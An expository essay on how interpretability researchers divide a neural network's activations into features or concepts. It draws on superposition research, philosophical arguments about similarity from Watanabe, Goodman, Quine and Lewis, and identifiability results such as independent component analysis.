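# Features or Concepts: How to Divide Up What a Neural Network Represents

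## What it means to divide a representation into features or concepts

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small arithmetic steps. The input may be the brightness values of a photograph or the numerical codes for the words of a sentence, and the output may be the label "dog" or a guess at the next word. Engineers choose the network's layout and training procedure. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the training data. Nobody decides what any particular number should stand for, so interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards.

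Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and, in many designs, passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. A layer of 512 neurons therefore produces a list of 512 activations for each input to the network, and that list is the layer's internal state.

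If each neuron is treated as an axis, the list is a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Every photograph or sentence the network processes has a point in this space. A direction is a line through the space that represents a fixed mixture of neurons, and some property of the inputs may vary along it. In a language model, for example, points further along one direction might come from more cheerful sentences. A single neuron's axis is just one of infinitely many directions.

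A point in activation space has no obvious divisions, so anyone who wants to say that the network represents dogs or sarcasm must first divide the network's state, or the inputs that produce it, into units.

### Extracting units or looking for them

Feature-based accounts take the units from the network and name them afterwards. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They ran text through a small language model, recorded the activations of a layer of 512 neurons, and trained a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rebuilds each recorded state from a few active units) to find a set of directions. They then looked at which passages activated each unit and described what those passages had in common. The search used no human labels, so a bad name would not change the unit itself.

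Concept-based accounts start with a concept that a researcher picks. The researcher collects inputs with and without it and checks whether some part of the network responds differently to the two sets. The check often uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from the activations. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites a definition by Freiesleben that fits this procedure. As the paper reports it, a part of a model represents a human concept only if that part activates when the input contains instances of the concept. Engineers can also build concepts into a network. In a concept bottleneck model, every prediction passes through a layer whose units stand for concepts that people chose beforehand.

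In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the model cannot discover anything outside such a list, and that accuracy falls when the list omits something the task needs. They suggest that discovery methods may be better for safety work, which is often concerned with failures nobody has thought of. They also describe newer concept-based methods that extract candidate concepts from the activations, so the border between the two accounts is not sharp.

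Human vocabulary also changes over time. Votsis (2025), in *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations*, notes that the ancient concept of a planet included the Sun and the Moon but excluded the Earth, and that relativity theory split the classical concept of mass into rest mass and relativistic mass. A test for "planet" would have had different right answers in Ptolemy's time. An extracted unit, however, may have no name in any period, and a researcher can then do little more than list the inputs that activate it.

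### What the word "feature" refers to

Researchers have used "feature" to mean several things. In statistics and much of machine learning, it is a variable in the data, such as a patient's age, and Votsis uses the word this way. People who study the insides of networks usually mean something else, though not always the same thing. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an influential essay on image networks, defines a feature in its glossary as a scalar function of the input, which is a rule that assigns one number to each input. The glossary adds that the features in the essay are directions and often single neurons. The body of the essay uses the word both for parts of the network, such as curve detectors, and for parts of a dog, such as the head, when it describes neurons that recognise "dog related features".

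Researchers still define "feature" in different ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts, while *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) defines them as human-interpretable properties that activations encode.

Philosophers of mind distinguish the content of a representation, which is what it is about, from its vehicle, which is the thing that carries the content. On a map, a blue line is a vehicle and the river is its content. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, brought the distinction to interpretability, where a curve in a photograph is content and the neuron that fires at curves is a vehicle. Whether an image model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things is a question about content. It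 may call for different methods than the question about vehicles, which is whether the model uses single neurons or directions that run across many neurons. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its own terms. In that paper, a feature is a pattern in the input that a layer encodes, the feature vector is the direction that encodes it, and the feature activation is a number for how strongly the pattern is present.

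A researcher can divide contents or vehicles, and the two divisions need not match. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that the same content may have other vehicles elsewhere in the network. A reader commenting on Williams's post raises another ambiguity, which is that some researchers identify vehicles by local statistics of the activations and others by their effect on the whole computation.

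Linguists also use "feature" to mean a component of a word's meaning, in a method for describing vocabulary called componential analysis. "Stallion" combines the components horse, male and adult, while "mare" replaces male with female. "Colt" and "filly" are their young counterparts. By itself, such an analysis describes only content, not the vehicle that carries it.

Barez and colleagues propose definitions that connect the two sides. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. A feature is a geometric structure in activation space, such as a direction, whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and helps cause the behaviour associated with that concept. A feature is therefore a vehicle with a content attached, so nobody can count a network's features without first deciding which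 concepts are distinct. The survey's running text ties features to human-interpretable concepts, but its formal definition drops that restriction.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried three definitions of a feature and were not fully content with any. The first counts every function of the input as a feature, which includes "cat" and "car" but also "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which look more like mixtures. The second counts only properties that humans can understand, which excludes anything a protein-folding model might discover before chemists understand it. They settled on the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular. Their objection to "cat plus car" relies on a prior sense of which items are units and which are mixtures, which arithmetic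 alone does not provide.

### Four objects, described twice

A small example shows why. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its inputs are a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, all equally common. The first neuron outputs +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second outputs +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. The four inputs then map to the points (±1, ±1), which are the corners of a square.

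If we now rotate both axes by 45 degrees and leave the points where they are, a point with colour coordinate *x* and shape coordinate *y* has new coordinates *u* = (*x* + *y*)/√2 and *v* = (*y* − *x*)/√2.

| Object | Colour (*x*) | Shape (*y*) | Turned axis *u* | Turned axis *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | +1 | +1 | +√2 | 0 |
| Red square | +1 | −1 | 0 | −√2 |
| Blue circle | −1 | +1 | 0 | +√2 |
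| Blue square | −1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 |

The rotation preserves every distance. Objects that differ only in colour or only in shape are 2 apart under either description, and objects that differ in both are 2√2, or about 2.83, apart. No information is lost either, since *x* = (*u* − *v*)/√2 recovers the colour. But the new axes no longer correspond to colour and shape. The *u* axis runs from blue squares to red circles, with the other two objects at zero, and English has no word for what it measures.

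Whether the turned axes are a worse division than colour and shape depends on the partitioning criterion, the rule for preferring one division to another. Sparsity, meaning few non-zero numbers per object, favours the turned axes, because each object needs one non-zero number there and two on the colour and shape axes. Statistical independence favours colour and shape, because knowing that an object is red reveals nothing about its shape, whereas a non-zero *u* guarantees that *v* is zero. Greatest variance favours neither pair, since the variance is 1 in every direction. All three criteria are reasonable, and none is defined in terms of colour or shape.

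The same four objects also help to separate three kinds of division that discussions of "units" tend to confuse. A partition, in the strict sense, puts every object in exactly one group. There are 15 partitions of four objects and 115,975 of ten. Three of the 15 produce two pairs. One sorts by colour, one sorts by shape, and the third puts the red circle with the blue square and the red square with the blue circle. The third sorts the objects by whether *u* is zero, although the pairing looks arbitrary at first.

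A set of axes, by contrast, has exactly as many axes as the space has dimensions and gives every object a value on each one. Rotating the axes by any angle produces another legitimate set, so there are infinitely many candidates.

An overlapping dictionary contains more directions than there are dimensions, and it describes each state as a sum of a few of them. One dictionary for the example has separate directions for red, blue, circle and square, two of which are active for each object. Another has one direction per object, and only one is active at a time. The second is sparser, but it only lists the inputs and leaves out what the red objects have in common. The observer has to choose how many directions to include as well as which ones. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 units for the same 512 neurons.

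Sometimes the network's computation singles out certain axes. Elhage and colleagues consider a layer whose output feeds straight into the next set of weights. Applying any invertible transformation to the activations and undoing it in those weights gives an identical model with different axes. If a function such as the ReLU comes in between, an arbitrary transformation can no longer be undone this way, because the function acts on each neuron separately. In the example, a ReLU on the colour and shape axes turns the four states into (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which are still all different. A ReLU on the turned axes sends both the red square and the blue square to (0, 0), so later layers receive the same input for both. Elhage and colleagues call axes that the computation singles out a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for them.

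A privileged basis makes a network's features more likely to align with its neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. Many researchers concluded that neurons were the wrong units and turned to sparse dictionaries, such as those learned by sparse autoencoders. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in the MLP layers of language models are as sparse a basis as the units of sparse autoencoders. If this holds, sparsity alone is not a reason to prefer either one.

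### Superposition and polysemanticity

Two technical terms dominate the debate about neurons, and people often treat them as one.

The superposition hypothesis is that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. At most *n* directions in an *n*-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with *n*, so a layer can represent many more than *n* features with some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues state the condition using a matrix *W* whose columns are the feature directions. The representation is in superposition if *W*ᵀ*W* has no inverse, which is always the case when *W* has more columns than the layer has dimensions.

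"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrates superposition in a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also registers at about 0.31 of its strength on each neighbour. This interference matters less often when features are rarer.

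A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated, like the well-known neuron that fires at cat faces and the fronts of cars. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation affect behaviour connected with both concepts. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one thing.

Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, because there are more features than neurons, but polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. If the two neurons in the example lay along the turned axes, the first would respond partly to redness and partly to roundness, so it would look polysemantic to an observer who thinks in colours and shapes. Yet nothing would be in superposition, because the layer would hold only two features in two dimensions.

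Bricken and colleagues describe a case in which training favors a polysemantic neuron without superposition. Four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, A to D, each predict a different next word, and the model has one neuron that either fires or stays silent. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss (the penalty training tries to reduce) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. The model has not stored A and B as separate features, because the neuron responds the same way to both. Barez and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arise even though there are enough neurons for every feature. Counting polysemantic neurons therefore provides only weak evidence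 for superposition. The success of a sparse dictionary is also weak evidence, because the dictionary can find interpretable units where there is no superposition.

Loose use of terms adds to the confusion. Olah and colleagues introduced "superposition" to describe a car detector that the next layer spread over neurons mainly devoted to dogs, without comparing the number of features to the number of dimensions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* calls a feature polysemantic when it is a combination of several neurons. This describes how the network encodes the feature but leaves open how many things the feature represents.

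Both terms also depend on a prior list of units. Polysemanticity clearly does, since somebody has to judge that cats and cars are unrelated. Superposition does too, though less obviously, because it sounds like a fact of geometry. If colour and shape are each one feature that takes positive and negative values, the four-object layer holds two features in two dimensions and is not in superposition. If red, blue, circle and square are separate features, the same layer with the same activations holds four features in two dimensions and passes the matrix test for superposition.

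### Three things "neutral" can mean

A partition would be neutral if it did not presuppose the vocabulary, method or theory it is used to evaluate. These three requirements are separate, so a partition can meet one but not another.

Feature-based accounts are meant to be independent of the observer's vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder learns from activations without labels, so in principle it could find *u* and *v* even if the researcher only has words for colours and shapes. But people still choose the layer, the text, the size of the dictionary and the weight on sparsity, and they use their own vocabulary to name the features. Barez and colleagues remark that calling something a "borzoi detector" reflects a human and possibly subjective choice.

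A division is reproducible across methods if different procedures, or different networks, yield the same units. Elhage and colleagues say that the same features form reliably across models, and they count this in favour of features. The survey evidence is more mixed. Barez and colleagues find support for a weak version of the claim, that networks share algorithms and recurring patterns, and less for the strong version, that their internal representations converge on a common form. Agreement can also result from a bias the methods share, as when ten methods agree on the turned axes because they all reward sparsity.

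The hardest demand is that researchers with rival theories should both be able to accept the partition before they know what it will show. Suppose one researcher thinks the network sorts objects by colour and shape, and another thinks it sorts them by *u* and *v*. A test that scores candidate units against colour labels favours the first theory from the start. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without treating any one level as the real one, and on this view a decomposition is a tool that suits some purposes and not others. This argument is persuasive about levels, but it does not settle the choice between two sets of axes at the same level, where researchers may want the same thing from their units and still disagree about which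 are right. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic on whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features, though they take the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign that features are more than a convenient description.

Distances between states depend on a choice of scale, even though turning the axes preserves them and the two researchers therefore agree on them. Doubling the colour neuron's activation and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged, with or without a ReLU. The red circle is then 4 away from the blue circle but still 2 away from the red square. Which of the two it resembles more depends on how much colour counts relative to shape, and the network's behaviour doesn't determine that.

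## Arguments from logic that similarity depends on a choice of properties

Measuring how far apart two states are requires a scale for each property. Counting their common properties seems to need no scale and no theory, but it cannot show that two dogs are more alike than a dog and a teapot if every possible property counts once. In 1969, the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that any two different objects have equally many properties in common under this condition. He named the result the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because by this count a cygnet and a duckling are as similar as two ducklings.

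### The ugly duckling theorem

The shortest proof treats a property as a class, meaning any set of objects. To form a class from *n* objects, we decide whether to include each one, so there are 2ⁿ possible classes, including the empty one. For any two of the objects, *A* and *B*, 2ⁿ⁻² classes contain both, because we can still include or leave out each of the other *n* − 2 objects. By the same reasoning, 2ⁿ⁻² classes contain *A* without *B*, and another 2ⁿ⁻² contain *B* without *A*. These numbers depend on *n*, but not on which two objects we choose.

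With three objects, two ducklings and a cygnet, there are eight classes.

| Pair | Classes that contain both | Number |
|---|---|---|
| First and second duckling | the two ducklings; all three birds | 2 |
| First duckling and cygnet | the first duckling and the cygnet; all three birds | 2 |
| Second duckling and cygnet | the second duckling and the cygnet; all three birds | 2 |

Each member of a pair also belongs to two classes that exclude the other. If similarity is the number of properties two objects share divided by the number that at least one of them has, every pair scores 2/(2 + 2 + 2), or one third. The score is one third for any finite number of objects because the powers of two cancel.

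Counting whole partitions doesn't distinguish between pairs either, because every pair is grouped together in the same number of partitions. Four objects have 15 partitions, and any given pair is together in five of them, because keeping two objects together is like partitioning three objects. For ten objects, the figure is 21,147 out of 115,975.

Someone might object that an arbitrary set of objects is not a property. Watanabe's own version of the argument uses predicates, which are descriptions such as "is red". Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* reconstructs the proof. Suppose speakers may join predicates freely with "and", "or" and "not". Some predicates are then complete descriptions, which settle everything the vocabulary can express about an object. Each object satisfies exactly one complete description, and every other predicate that anything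 could satisfy is equivalent to several complete descriptions joined by "or". With *n* complete descriptions there are 2ⁿ predicates, and any two objects with different complete descriptions share 2ⁿ⁻² of them.

For a die, the complete descriptions are "lands one" to "lands six", which produce 64 predicates. A die that lands two shares 16 of these with a die that lands four, including "lands on an even number", and also 16 with a die that lands five, including "lands two or five".

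Many philosophers have presented this as a problem about infinity, since any two things share infinitely many properties. Blumson points out that the argument works even for finite vocabularies, so a better treatment of infinity would not solve the problem.

### Which predicates are basic?

An obvious response is to count only simple predicates, such as "red" and "circle", and ignore the compounds. In the earlier example of a red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square, the red circle then matches the red square on one predicate, the blue circle on one and the blue square on none, as most people would expect.

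But the result depends on the vocabulary. A language could instead have "red" and "matched" as its two basic predicates, where "matched" applies to red circles and blue squares.

| Compared with the red circle | Agreements on "red" and "circle" | Agreements on "red" and "matched" |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 1 | 0 |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 |

The blue square is the least similar object in one column and ties for the most similar in the other. Each vocabulary can express everything the other can, and logic alone does not make either one simpler. English speakers can define "matched" as a compound of colour and shape, but speakers of the other language can define "circle" as a compound too, meaning anything that is both red and matched, or neither.

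In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman used the same symmetry to attack the idea that past observations alone determine what people should expect. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second hypothesis predicts that emeralds first examined after *t* will be blue, without any emerald having to change colour.

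Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be rejected just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition needs to mention a time depends on which predicates a speaker starts with. He introduced a companion predicate, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise. Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in a great many past predictions and "grue" in almost none, so "green" is the better predicate to extend to new cases. Entrenchment depends on the history of a language, so a feature-based account that is meant to avoid human vocabulary cannot rely on it.

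### Goodman's case against similarity

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), Goodman extended the criticism to similarity in general and tested several definitions. If two things are similar when they share at least one property, everything is similar to everything. If they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. Counting shared properties gives every pair the same number, as Watanabe had proved. Weighting the properties by importance distinguishes between pairs, but importance changes with context and interest. At an airport check-in, a spectator may compare bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers care about destination and ownership.

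Specifying how two things are similar removes the ambiguity, but Goodman argued that it also makes the word "similar" unnecessary. For example, "the two bags are similar in being red" just means that both bags are red.

Another of Goodman's examples shows how a method that builds groups from pairwise similarity can go wrong. Take three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Each pair has a colour in common, but no colour is common to all three. A procedure that forms a group whenever every pair in it is similar would group the discs as if all three shared a quality. In 2007, Hannes Leitgeb worked out conditions under which such a procedure does recover the original properties. One condition is that no property may fall entirely within another, so a scheme could not include both "scarlet" and "red".

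Goodman also doubted that single qualities are easier to compare than whole objects. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D beside it than to the C an octave above, yet a listener may find the two Cs more alike. Psychologists can build a map of pitches or colours from many people's comparisons, and Goodman accepted such a map as a standard if different methods produced nearly the same one. But he denied that anyone could check it against ordinary judgements of similarity, which vary too much with circumstances. In his view, laboratory results "create rather than reflect" the measure. That seems too strong where the methods agree, since the experimenters did not invent that agreement. It reflects how people compare things, at least in a laboratory and with things an experimenter chose.

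Goodman concluded that similarity was of little use in philosophy, though he allowed that it was serviceable in everyday talk. Psychologists have been more successful with it than that suggests. In Amos Tversky's contrast model of 1977, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

*s*(*a*, *b*) = θ*f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α*f*(*A* − *B*) − β*f*(*B* − *A*).

Here *A* and *B* are the lists of features of objects *a* and *b*. The three terms cover the features the objects share, those only *a* has and those only *b* has. The function *f* measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Unequal α and β explain why people judge North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. The model is precise, and its weights can change with context, so similarity need not be too vague for science. But the psychologist has to supply the features and weights.

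### Murphy and Medin on theories

Psychologists faced the same problem when explaining why some categories are coherent. A common explanation was that dogs seem to form a natural group because they share more attributes than, say, things to save from a fire. In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985), Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin objected that people can find as many common attributes as they like for any two things. A plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 1,000 kilograms, less than 1,001 kilograms, and so on. Shared attributes cannot explain why a category is coherent unless something has already determined which attributes are relevant.

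Murphy and Medin proposed that people select properties using their theories, which are mostly everyday beliefs about what causes what. Gills, fins and a streamlined body belong together in the concept of a fish because people think they work together to let it live and swim in water. People can also use theories to extend a category to cases its usual attributes don't cover. Someone who jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed may strike onlookers as drunk, even though nobody lists jumping into pools among the attributes of drunk people.

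Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors (2024), in *Conceptual Coherence*, object that explaining concepts by theories is circular, because theories consist of propositions and propositions consist of concepts. This objection is less damaging if the aim is only to explain how someone who already has some concepts acquires others. They also object that several theories can fit the same data, and that nobody has explained why people hold one intuitive biology and not another that emphasises different causes. This second objection is more serious for anyone who wants a neutral partition of what a network represents. Two researchers with rival theories of the network would select different attributes, and that disagreement is why they wanted a neutral partition.

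Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors propose measuring coherence without theories. They consider a concept coherent to the extent that its attributes vary together, as beak shape and feeding habits do across bird species. They use ideas from principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which data vary most, to estimate how far a simpler description can replace the full list of attributes.

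Choosing axes by greatest variance works only after someone has chosen the attributes and their scales. In the four-object example, where variance does not distinguish between the two pairs of axes, doubling the scale for colour makes colour the first component. Standardising every attribute to the same variance would prevent this, but that is also a choice of weights.

### Quine's innate spacing of qualities

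W. V. Quine (1969), in the essay "Natural Kinds", agreed that defining similarity by counting shared properties leaves the problem of what to count as a property. But he argued that people and animals are born with a sense of similarity and could not learn without one. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, Quine describes an animal that is rewarded for responding to a red circle. It will then respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without some prior spacing of qualities, all stimuli would be "equally alike and equally different", and the animal could not form a habit.

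In an extract reprinted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine suggests that natural selection produced this sense of similarity, insofar as it fits regularities in nature and makes simple predictions succeed. This answers Goodman on a practical level, because it explains why nobody learns "grue" first. But similarity still depends on a choice of properties, and that choice evolved in creatures with particular senses and needs. Bees, which see ultraviolet light, presumably judge the similarity of colours differently from humans.

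In the same extract, Quine says that people develop standards of similarity beyond the innate one as they grow up, and that science eventually develops its own, more objective standards. A whale looks like a fish, but zoologists group it with cows. A trained neural network also treats some inputs as more alike than others, but its training may not have produced the standard of similarity that evolution gave humans. Researchers who judge the network's units by human similarity are assuming that the two standards agree.

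### Lewis's natural properties

Quine's spacing depends on the creature, but David Lewis held that some properties are privileged independently of any creature. In 1983 he accepted that every class of things, however odd, has a corresponding property, and observed that properties in this broad sense cannot explain resemblance. He argued that only a small minority, the natural properties, make things genuinely alike. On this view "grue" and "matched" stand for real properties, but not very natural ones.

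If Lewis is right, the properties don't have to be chosen, but they still have to be discovered, which is difficult. His clearest examples are the charges and masses of particles, which are known from physics, but as Jonathan Schaffer has objected, ordinary objects usually resemble each other in other respects. Two teapots, for example, look alike because of their shape and colour. A full account would need to say which larger-scale properties derive their naturalness from physics, and how.

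Blumson tests whether logical rules could identify the properties that matter for similarity. One rule allows only predicates that something actually satisfies. This excludes "travels faster than light", but every pair of objects still has a similarity score of one third. A much stricter rule allows only complete descriptions. Each object then has a single property that no different object shares, so every pair scores zero.

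The philosopher David Armstrong proposed rules between these extremes. He denied that there are disjunctive properties ("red or square") but accepted conjunctive ones ("red and circular") whenever something has both parts. So if something is both red and a circle, there is also a property of being a red circle. But "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or a red circle". Armstrong's rules forbid joining two different properties with "or", so red and red circle must be the same property. By the same argument, circle is the same property as red circle, and therefore the same as red. Each object ends up with only one property, and every pair of different objects again scores zero.

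Blumson's solution is to keep all the properties and weight them. Each has a degree of "peculiarity" between 0 and 1, and its weight is 1 minus that number. When nothing satisfies both parts of an "or" predicate, Blumson requires its peculiarity to be at least the sum of its parts' peculiarities. He doesn't require it to equal the sum, because if red is as peculiar as yellow, and orange is as peculiar as purple, then "red or orange" would be exactly as peculiar as "yellow or purple", although red and orange things look more alike. Under his rule, the peculiarity of "yellow or purple" can be higher.

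These rules give different pairs different degrees of similarity, but they do not determine the weights. They allow someone to give "matched" a peculiarity of 0.1 and "red" a peculiarity of 0.5, which makes the red circle more similar to the blue square than to the red square if the other weights are suitable. Blumson leaves open whether the weights measure objective naturalness, as Lewis thought, or subjective importance, as Goodman did.

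### Kinds held together by a mechanism

Richard Boyd, a philosopher of science, offered a more practical account of what makes some groupings natural. He held that a kind is a cluster of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Dogs tend to have fur, four legs and a good sense of smell because they inherit genes from common ancestors and develop in similar ways. No single property is essential, so a dog that loses a leg is still a dog. John Stuart Mill had noticed a related difference between groupings in the nineteenth century. White things need have nothing in common except their whiteness, but scientists keep discovering new properties that animals share, or that samples of sulphur share.

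Where a mechanism exists, this is the strongest of the four replies, because it explains why a classification supports predictions. In ordinary life, no mechanism ties red circles to blue squares, while dogs share an ancestry that doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary. But causes do not always determine where a kind ends. Ancestry links dogs to each other, but also to wolves and, further back, to all other mammals. In a 2009 paper on mechanisms and natural kinds, Carl Craver argued that human interests partly determine where one mechanism stops and when two mechanisms count as the same type.

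The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes biologists' long debate over which criteria should assign an organism to a species, and notes that gradual evolution makes it hard to tell when a new species has begun. Philosophers of chemistry have also questioned whether microscopic structure alone defines chemical kinds, which had seemed the easiest kinds to define.

Khalidi notes that philosophers who believe that kinds have essences, and many who don't, require natural kinds to be discoverable by science. Definition alone therefore cannot settle which kinds are natural. But different sciences investigate different things, so the requirement does not guarantee a single list of natural kinds.

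### Gärdenfors's convex regions

Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces comes closest to the geometry of activation space. A conceptual space has dimensions such as hue, saturation and brightness, and similarity decreases with distance. Dimensions that always occur together form a domain, as those three do for colour. Gärdenfors proposed that natural properties are convex regions of a single domain. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. "Green" would be one such region, but "grue" depends on colour and time of examination, so it does not fit within the colour domain.

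In the four-object example, convexity rules out sorting the objects into matched and unmatched. The line from the red circle to the blue square crosses the line from the red square to the blue circle, so the two pairs cannot fit into separate convex regions. Sorting by colour or by shape produces pairs that can. Rotating or stretching the axes does not uncross the lines, so in this respect convexity is more neutral than sparsity or variance.

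However, whether a category forms a convex region depends on which dimensions the space has. Suppose the layer's two neurons instead output +1 or −1 for red or blue and for matched or unmatched. The objects still occupy the corners of a square, but in a different arrangement. Now the matched and unmatched objects fit into separate convex regions, while the line joining the two circles crosses the line joining the two squares. Musical pitch is a less artificial example. On a scale of frequencies, other notes lie between the notes called C, but on a circle of note names all the Cs occupy the same point.

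A full partition also requires a metric (a rule for measuring distance) and a prototype (the most typical example) for each concept. Each point then belongs to the concept whose prototype is nearest. Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors explain that the metric and the prototypes together determine a unique partition, but that the choice of metric can vary.

Suppose the prototypes are the red circle at (1, 1) and the blue square at (−1, −1), and a square of weaker red lies at (0.5, −1). It is about 2.06 from the red circle and 1.5 from the blue square, so it belongs with the blue square. If we double the colour scale, the distances become about 2.24 and 3, so it belongs with the red circle. Gärdenfors's account therefore replaces the choice of properties with a choice of dimensions, metric and prototypes. Psychologists can investigate all three in people, and field studies of colour words test whether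 speakers of different languages have similar prototypes.

A network's layer provides coordinates, which Goodman's bare objects lacked. This is an advantage, but the researcher still chooses which layer to examine, and different layers may arrange the same inputs differently. Some theorems give conditions under which the data determine a unique set of axes, but those conditions are also assumptions.

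### What a purpose can settle

Watanabe's theorem gives every property the same weight, and on that assumption the objects alone do not favour any division. Some divisions can still serve a given purpose better than others. Suppose a machine jams whenever it is fed a red object. Sorting the four objects by colour predicts every jam, while sorting them by shape or into matched and unmatched does no better than guessing. This result doesn't depend on the sorter's language. Someone whose only basic predicates were "circle" and "matched" would need a compound predicate to pick out the red objects, but that predicate would still predict every jam.

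Two researchers who disagree about a network's units could likewise agree in advance on something the units should predict, such as how the output changes when someone alters the layer. This would be a fair test if the units make different predictions about the cases they try. It could not separate units that differ only in cases they haven't tried, as "green" and "grue" do before time *t*. A unit that has responded only to green objects in every test might still respond to blue ones in inputs nobody has tried.

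## Mathematical proofs about when a decomposition is unique

Many feature-based methods assume that a layer's state is a weighted sum of directions. In symbols, *x* = *Ds*, where *x* is the list of activations, the columns of the matrix *D* are the directions, and *s* lists how strongly each direction is active. Researchers can record *x*, but they have to infer both *D* and *s*.

Reconstruction error alone does not determine *D*. For any invertible matrix *R*, the directions *DR*⁻¹ with the strengths *Rs* produce the same activations, because *DR*⁻¹*Rs* = *Ds*. In the four-object example, *R* could be the 45-degree rotation that produced *u* and *v*, so both pairs of axes give the same reconstruction error.

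More data does not help. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameter values always predict different distributions of observations. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, use a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A program draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads unless the number is negative. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses is enough to work out μ and σ separately. To make *D* identifiable, researchers have to assume more about the strengths or the directions.

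### Independent sources

Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding hidden causes behind measurements, assumes that the strengths are uncorrelated and Gaussian, meaning that they follow bell curves. These assumptions don't determine *D* uniquely. If the strengths have equal variance, their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. There are also fewer equations than unknowns. Apart from its mean, a Gaussian distribution is determined by its variances and covariances. For 512 neurons there are 131,328 of these, while a square *D* has 262,144 entries.

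Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the strengths are statistically independent and that at most one of them is Gaussian. If there are as many directions as neurons and no noise, these assumptions determine *D* up to the order, sign and scale of its columns. Sums of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA can search for the axes along which the data are least Gaussian.

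For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, excess kurtosis is the average fourth power minus 3, and it equals zero for a Gaussian. Across the four objects, colour and shape each take the values +1 and −1, so each has an excess kurtosis of −2. The *u* axis takes the values +√2, 0, 0 and −√2, whose fourth powers average 2, so its excess kurtosis is −1. An axis at an angle θ to the colour axis has an excess kurtosis of −2 + sin²(2θ). This is furthest from zero for colour and shape, so ICA picks them.

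Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for smooth distributions. When variables are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of functions of one variable each, so all its mixed second derivatives are zero. If a rotation *A* turns one set of independent variables into another, then *A*ᵀ diag(*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ) *A* must therefore be diagonal, where *d*ᵢ is the second derivative of the log density of variable *i*. For Gaussian variables with equal variance, every *d*ᵢ is the same constant, so any rotation meets this condition. For other distributions the *d*ᵢ vary, so there is a point where they all differ, and at that point only reorderings and sign changes meet the condition. The result still holds if one variable is Gaussian, because its constant *d*ᵢ can still differ from the others.

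ICA does not determine the scale of each direction, so distances between objects depend on which scale is chosen. It also assumes that features are independent and that there are no more features than neurons. Both assumptions are doubtful for language models, because a sentence that mentions Paris is more likely than others to mention France, and under superposition there are more features than neurons.

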